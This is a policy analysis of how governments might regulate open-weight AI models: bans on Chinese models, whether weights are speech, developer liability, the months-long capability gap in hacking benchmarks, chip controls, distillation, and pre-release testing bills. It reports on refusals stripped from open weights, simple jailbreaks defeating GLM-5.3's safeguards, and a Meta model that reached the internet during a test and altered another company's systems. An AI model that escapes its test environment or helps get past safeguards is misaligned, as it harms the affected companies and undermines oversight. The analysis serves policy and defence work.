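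Other countries could lose access too, because many of them download models from American sites and run them on American clouds. Sharma reports that Malaysian officials value Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". A hosting ban would show them that Washington can cut off access even to Chinese models. Sharma is less convinced that the models bring independence, because a government that has the weights can keep them forever but still needs the next version, and often the Chinese cloud services and chips that come with it. This weakens the sovereignty argument against a ban, but a ban would still remove one of the few ways these countries can play the United States and China off against each other.

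The strength of the case for a ban depends on the ban's purpose. If the government wants to keep software it distrusts out of sensitive systems, purchasing rules already do that at much lower cost. If it wants to punish copying, it can sanction the company that copied, though the evidence against K3 is disputed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, also thinks distillation can't explain K3's performance. If the government wants to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, country of origin is a poor test, because an equally capable American model would be as useful to them. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead require safety testing for models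 from every country.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that publish models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin argues that a general US ban on open-weight models would cede the world market to China and make the safety risks worse. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, a subsidy would also increase the number of publishers that the US government can give orders to.

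### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government can regulate speech, and it is unclear whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not they are.

The closest precedents concern source code. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling isn't binding, and the government relaxed its rules.

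Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because people don't use weights, such as the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's K3, to communicate with each other. Weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point about what models write, since a chatbot may express an opinion that everyone at the company rejects. The essay accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment. But according to another Lawfare essay, language models are made from human expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech". If courts accepted that claim, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose by the narrowest available means.

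Courts could also take a middle course. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A rule against publishing the weights of models that can build working cyberattacks would fit this reasoning fairly well. The same reasoning would not support banning Chinese models for repeating Communist Party positions, since that ban would depend on what the models write. Moonshot, which is in Beijing, probably has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its model might have a right to receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it.

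Licensing is particularly difficult because it stops publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. The Supreme Court set out what such a system needs in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To keep a film off the screen, the censor must go to court and prove the case there, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials can't approve only the speakers they like.

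For weights, this might mean a published list of dangerous capabilities, a testing deadline of perhaps 60 days, and permission to publish if the government misses the deadline. The agency would have to bring its evidence to a judge, who could hear the sensitive parts in private. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models had none of these protections. Adding them would make a licensing system slower and more expensive to run, and a deadline could allow the release of a dangerous model when testers fall behind. But courts would be less likely to strike down the system in its first lawsuit, and developers would have less reason to fear political favouritism.

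### Who pays for harm from a modified copy

If the criminal group uses its copy to shut down a hospital, the hospital can sue the criminals, provided someone finds them. It is harder to decide whether the hospital should also be able to sue the developer that published the original weights.

The argument for holding the developer liable is that it could foresee the harm and was the last party able to prevent it. Removing refusals is cheap and common, so a developer that publishes a capable model knows that somebody will do it. Only the developer could have filtered the training data or delayed the release. It may also be the only party that victims can identify and that has money. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

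One objection to holding the developer liable is that it cannot control what strangers do with the model, and courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for a criminal's deliberate act. Many American states also protect manufacturers when someone has substantially altered a product, though some make an exception for alterations the manufacturer could have foreseen. Full liability could also prevent worthwhile releases, because a developer that gives a model away receives only a small part of its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is worth $500 million to its users and $20 million to its developer, and that the expected harm is $100 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would not publish, although the release would do far more good than damage. With no liability, however, it would publish even if the expected harm were $1 billion.

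A negligence rule avoids the worst of both results by making the developer pay only if it skipped reasonable precautions, such as fine-tuning the model for misuse before release to see how dangerous it became. But courts would have to decide which precautions were reasonable at the time of release, and the best precautions change every year.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, took roughly this approach. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have taken over that responsibility. Removing refusals costs far less, so if the bill had become law and a Californian company had made K3, that company would have remained responsible for the altered version in this example.

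The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, imposes stricter liability. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries from defects without proof of carelessness. Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, which protects the original developer if the modification caused the defect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption clearly covers hobbyists, but courts will have to decide whether it covers a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid service.

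Liability works best against developers with assets where the victim can sue. An American hospital that won a judgment against Moonshot would struggle to collect it in China, so strict rules would fall mainly on American and European publishers. If those publishers withdrew, more users would turn to models whose developers victims can't effectively sue. Holding the companies that host models responsible would partly solve this for models that people rent, but not for copies that people run themselves.

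Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a "safe harbor" to increase the number of American publishers of open-weight models. It would protect laboratories from antitrust law, but not from claims over modified copies. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, but competition law might treat that cooperation as collusion. In return for permission to cooperate, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

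The proposal would make the original developers easier for U.S. law to reach, because more of the models that people download would come from American companies. It would also commit those companies to a series of irreversible releases, so the quality of the evaluation would matter a great deal. Congress could go further and protect developers that pass the evaluation from some lawsuits over modified copies. That would settle much of the uncertainty about liability, but it would also put evaluators under heavy pressure to pass developers, who would have so much to gain.

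## How many months separate closed models from open ones

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, bans, licences and liability rules for published weights would matter much less. A rule that covers only closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for roughly the length of that gap.

### How to measure the gap

The open-closed gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index 64 days earlier, a gap of about two months.

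By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes one, so an estimate made just before a major open-weight release can be much longer than one made just after. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was published, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

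The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident. If developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed ones, public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

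Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The published figures therefore measure only the gap between released closed models and open ones, and the companies' real lead may be longer.

### The British study of July 2026

The most detailed public measurement of the gap covers hacking. In July 2026 AISI compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

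GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also gave each model ten attempts at its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

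AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure came from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap narrowed.

The open-weight models were also cheaper on both the short tasks and the network attack. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison for the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Still, an attacker who waits a few months may pay much less for the same ability.

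AISI lists several limitations. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few network attack simulations, and they had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only hacking, and it could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

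### Results since July

Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack, but K3 had no verified successes on the harder of the report's two sets of tasks.

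Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in late August. In mid-October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with the best closed models of March or April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. If the gap is measured from GLM-5.3's release rather than from mid-October, it is about five months, which is within AISI's range.

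An open-weight model has since matched the closed models of June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, just under five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

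| Measure | Published | Open-weight model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| All abilities tested (CAISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
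| 32-step network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | Leading models | About 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General index (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at publication, 3 by December 3 |
| New simulated networks (AISI) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Just under 5 months |

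The gap for K3.1 Pro at publication was more than twice as long in AISI's hacking tests as on Raschka's general index. GLM-5.2, by contrast, is closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. A law that refers to "the gap" would therefore have to specify the ability being measured. But all these gaps are well under a year, so the fifth premise, that closed and open models are close in capability, is correct.

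Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if they stay five months behind closed models, because their abilities can grow just as fast. In July, no open-weight model was near the closed models released in April, but by November K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model released in June.

### What fits inside the window

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model on day 0 and in an open-weight model four to seven months later, between day 122 and day 213. The table compares several responses with that window.

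| Response | When it takes effect | Time left before the open-weight model appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report within 72 hours, if the developer notices an incident on day 0 | Day 3 | 119 to 210 days |
| The same report, if the developer takes 54 days to find the incident | Day 57 | 65 to 156 days |
| Executive order issued on day 3 that lasts 18 days | Day 3 to day 21 | 101 to 192 days after the order ends |
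| Statute signed on day 0 that takes effect a year later | Day 365 | None, as it is 152 to 243 days late |

The incident report and the executive order both fit easily within the gap between closed and open models. But officials receive a report only after an incident, and it only gives them information. The order keeps the closed model from its users for 18 days, but the open-weight version still comes out later. To withhold the ability for the whole gap, a government would have to keep the order in force for months, which would also take the model away from defenders.

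The statute would miss the window even if legislators drafted and passed it in a single day. A law can help only if it is already in force on day 0 and gives officials powers they can use quickly. Even the European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act might be too slow, because the three-month objection period would leave officials only one to four months to draft the amendment.

Day 0 in this example is when the public learns of the closed model. If the developer had already used the model internally for two months and had told the regulator at the start, officials would have had two more months to prepare. Rules that require developers to disclose internal models can therefore give officials more time without slowing research.

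### Chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls and action against smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States can. He thinks these controls would mainly prevent authoritarian governments from getting ahead, but would also make it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

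Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. More computing power clearly improves models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training, and says this improved the model in every area.

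However, China's best open-weight model was only two to five months behind at publication, despite a sevenfold disadvantage in chips. Either Chinese developers make up for much of the shortage in other ways, or American companies get less from their extra chips than the ratio suggests. The national totals don't settle this, because they include chips that companies use to serve customers rather than to train models.

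The lag of Amazon's Ergo is also hard to explain by access to chips. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and can buy American chips freely, but on December 3 its model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Chip controls affect the gap between Chinese and American developers, but the gap between open and closed models also depends on what American companies decide to publish. Any of the leading American companies could close that gap in a day by releasing its best weights.

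Chip controls are also slow. Blocking a sale today affects models that a laboratory would have trained later, so the controls can't respond to an ability that has just appeared. If they work, they lengthen all later gaps between closed and open models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes much less computing than discovering the same behaviour from scratch. Amodei thinks it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. He says it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but can't help them match or overtake it. He wants governments to act against large-scale distillation.

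The joint test of K3 gave some support to Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot. The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the best American models. Closed models refuse many requests to build attacks, so a developer that copies their answers gets few examples of them. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

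K3.1 Pro counts somewhat against this explanation. It has the same base as K3, yet it matched Mythos 5 at hacking about three months after K3's weights came out. According to Moonshot, as summarised in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the skill came from security-related text in the general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. If so, Moonshot did not need Anthropic's answers to teach its model to hack. But Moonshot has an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

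Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5 before announcing K3, but it could have distilled older models. The public evidence can't show how many months distillation takes off the gap. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the developers have the means to do that.

### Shared ideas and deliberate delay

Developers also learn from each other's published research, and sometimes just from seeing that an approach works. OpenAI kept the training method for its o1 models private, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that also reasons at length before it answers. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 indicates how quickly another laboratory could catch up, but not how much DeepSeek relied on published work, its own discoveries or OpenAI's outputs.

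Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain from training their models continuously on user feedback. Developers that release their weights would find this advantage harder to copy because they see much less of how people use their models.

Open-weight developers can also choose to stay behind closed models. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a small example. Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro and, according to Maier, removed security-related data from two stages of training before releasing the weights. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's internal test of building exploits, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for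 at least three months.

This was a real sacrifice for a company selling a coding model, but the model kept most of the ability. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot's principle is also relative, so it permits the release of more dangerous open models as closed ones improve.

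### Whether each kind undermines rules for the other

Another part of the fifth premise is that when closed and open models are close in capability, each kind weakens the rules for the other. One version of this claim is that strict rules for closed models drive users to open ones. The June order against Anthropic led companies to discuss switching, but no study seems to compare what customers used before and after a rule changed.

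The effects of price and regulation would be hard to separate in such a study. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Interconnects predicts that open models will gain customers in repetitive automated work, for which a cheap model is often good enough. Many companies might therefore switch to open models even if closed models faced no new rules. For now, the claim that regulation causes switching is an inference from how customers usually behave.

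If Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos 5 worked, they kept that level of ability from most attackers for about five months. K3 was still far behind the best closed models in July, and no open-weight model is known to have matched Mythos 5 until K3.1 Pro came out in November. In late June, while Mythos 5 was under export restrictions, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that safeguards on closed models become pointless when anyone can download an equally capable model without them. Later tests suggest that this was premature.

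Those safeguards are much less useful now, at least against a criminal group that can afford to run K3.1 Pro. Safeguards on newer closed models still restrict access to abilities that no open-weight model has. The safeguards on any one closed model therefore stay useful for roughly the length of the gap, and developers have to safeguard each new generation.

The EU's code of practice and the Biden administration's withdrawn export rule both relax their requirements for closed models that an open-weight model has overtaken.

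Revenue thresholds can also exempt developers of capable models from the main duties in California and New York. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in revenue in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold, although its GLM-5.3 model was less than six months behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at hacking.

### Using the months to prepare

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic tried to use it that way with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Those organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Defenders had a little under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic,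 found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Repairing flaws is also risky, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published browser fixes to build attacks before the update reached users. If a company uses the window to find flaws but takes weeks to distribute the repairs, its last batch of fixes may help attackers.

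Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the head start mattered so much. A few weeks earlier, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, since little public sign of disaster had appeared more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. An attacker needs more than a working exploit, and Lambert expected more incidents but no sudden collapse. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

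The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are good evidence against the most alarming predictions about that release, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos in April. By late August, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws, so GLM-5.3's users faced better-protected software than those attackers would have. The calm may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation worked.

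Preparation also depends on who has access to the closed model. Organisations without Mythos Preview had to wait for their suppliers to fix the software they used. If the gap in biology is also about five months, that is far too little time to vaccinate a population.

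## Testing and approval before release for both kinds

Defenders can use the months between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open-weight model only if someone finds out early what the closed model can do. Testing before release could reveal this, and it is the only measure that people have seriously proposed for both kinds of model.

Pre-release testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer offers or publishes it. Testers may have the model attack a simulated network, ask it questions that someone making a pathogen would need answered, or let it work alone and look for signs of deception. These tests only produce information. An approval requirement lets a government act on that information by forbidding a release.

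A government can require developers to get a license before releasing a model, or it can let them release models unless officials use an emergency power to object. The choice matters most when officials are slow. A model waiting for a license stays off the market, whereas a model that needs no license can be released before officials act, and a late order achieves little if the model is open-weight.

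### The last check on an open-weight model

Testing before release is only one check among many for a closed model, because the developer can keep monitoring the model and restrict it later. Tech Policy Press describes a cybersecurity test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta put the model on sale on July 9, 2026 and disclosed the breach 27 days later, on August 5, when it could still restrict the model. But Meta also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a similar problem were discovered 27 days after that release, Meta could not restrict the copies people had already saved.

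To limit harm to the same level, a test must be more reliable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test wrongly passes one dangerous model in ten, and that such a model causes $50 million of harm each month criminals can use it. If the developer of a closed model notices the misuse and withdraws the model after a month, the expected harm per dangerous model tested is $5 million. If the model is open-weight and stays useful to criminals for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. To reduce that to $5 million, the test could miss only one dangerous model in 240. Nobody has shown that any test of a frontier model is that reliable.

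Testers can test a closed model with its classifiers on, since customers can't turn them off, but they have to test an open-weight model with the changes its users might make.

### The voluntary American system

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things:

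- A classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials and developers choose some of those partners together.

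The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

The order uses measured ability as its trigger, which avoids the problems of compute thresholds, and the NSA can revise the level without a new law. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are good. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

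The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that CAISI's position is weak because it rests on a decision by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, not a statute. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published the weights, too late for the United States to decide anything about the release.

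The administration has said little about the review programme that followed in August. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. They were responding to talk of restrictions on Chinese models and, in the commentary's view, went too far. The commentary also describes the programme as voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. The June 12 order against Anthropic makes that threat credible.

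If open-weight models are exempt, the government reviews only the models it could later order offline, not those that can't be recalled after release. This is partly defensible because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, so officials already know from tests of closed models roughly which abilities are coming. But those tests can't show which open-weight model will have an ability first, or whether its developer has removed the relevant training data.

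The system has since become less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

### The proposals in Congress

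The oldest of the main federal proposals began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have made CAISI permanent and had it write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three levels of duty:

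- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has to publish a report with the results of its risk assessments when it releases the model.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that assesses them at least every six months.

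The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. PolicyRisk puts the penalties for defying such an order at up to $10 million and ten years in prison.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the terms. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, but who would run the tests was still in dispute in September.

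Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

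The most recent House proposal is the SAFE AI Act, by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They released an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act |
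| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for larger developers | The most advanced capabilities | Frontier models and their developers | Frontier models |
| Tester | Licensed independent organisations, for the largest developers | In dispute | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Government staff inside the companies |
| Deadline | Report by release day; outside assessment at least every six months | Unsettled | Periodic tests; 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Before internal or external deployment |
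| Blocking power | Emergency order by Commerce | Government may block; the company may go to court | Commerce must persuade a court | Commerce may block |
| Open weights | Covered; publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new report | Unsettled | Anthropic's policy is to test both kinds | Publication would probably count as external deployment |
| Status | In House committees since July; Trahan has since revised it | No published text in September | Anthropic has promised changes | Discussion draft |

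Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. It is the only one of the group that would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.

Congress probably won't pass any of these bills this year. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Still, the political mood has shifted quickly. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three bills under discussion in December would override stronger state laws.

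### What the proposals would do about a published model

The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" a release. This is adequate for a closed model, because officials can read the report the next day and order the developer to suspend the model. For an open-weight model, the report and the weights could go online in the same minute, so officials would have no time to use the emergency power before the weights were public. The largest developers would have an outside evaluator who might warn of a danger earlier, but Z.ai earns far too little for the law to require one. Requiring the report 30 days before publication of the weights would fix much of this problem.

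The bill handles marginal risk more carefully. Information from a model does not count as a catastrophic risk if people can get something substantially similar from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't defend a release by pointing to last month's open-weight model, and the baseline would not rise with each release. But the part on weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's freely downloadable model already makes the same assistance public.

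A more serious flaw is that the Commerce Department may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department must consider an increase at least every two years. Raising the threshold would spare developers whose large models have fallen behind the frontier. But if a small model became dangerous through distillation or better training, officials could not extend the law to it.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it hardest to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the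 harm from not blocking it. That omission matters most for open-weight models. A developer could also release a model while lawyers were still preparing the case, unless a judge issued a temporary order first.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. The June 12 order cut off every user of Fable 5 on evidence that Anthropic had received only by telephone. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to convince a judge that the bypass put more than 50 lives or $1 billion at imminent risk, and it probably would have failed. Judges also expect such protections in any system that restricts speech in advance. A better balance might let officials halt publication for a few weeks on their own authority but require them to go to court for anything longer.

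After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the passage on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

The SAFE AI Act would grant the strongest powers. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It is the only proposal that could slow down the technology; the others respond to the pacing problem by trying to speed up the government. But the limits would apply only to companies subject to American law, and they would not bind people who have already downloaded a developer's last model.

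### The argument over testing open models

In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei disputed two of the July open letter's claims. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He would test every sufficiently capable model for hacking, biological and alignment risks and use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous.

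Supporters of open weights can reply that the same test would affect the two kinds of model very differently. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model have equal hacking skills and both exceed the test's limit. The closed model's developer can add a classifier, restrict the model to vetted customers and try again, but the open-weight developer has to make the model less capable or keep the weights private. Above some level of ability, requiring every model to pass would therefore amount to a ban on open weights. Researchers and businesses would lose the models they can study and adapt most freely because of a prediction that might be wrong.

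Amodei's side has a good argument that the unequal result reflects a real difference between the products. A closed model with a working classifier is less useful to a criminal than an open-weight model with the same capabilities. The letter's preference for acting on demonstrated harm works much better for scams run through a hosted model than for a published model that turns out to help with bioweapons. The letter's position is strongest for the large majority of open-weight models, which are far less capable than that, and Amodei would exempt those anyway.

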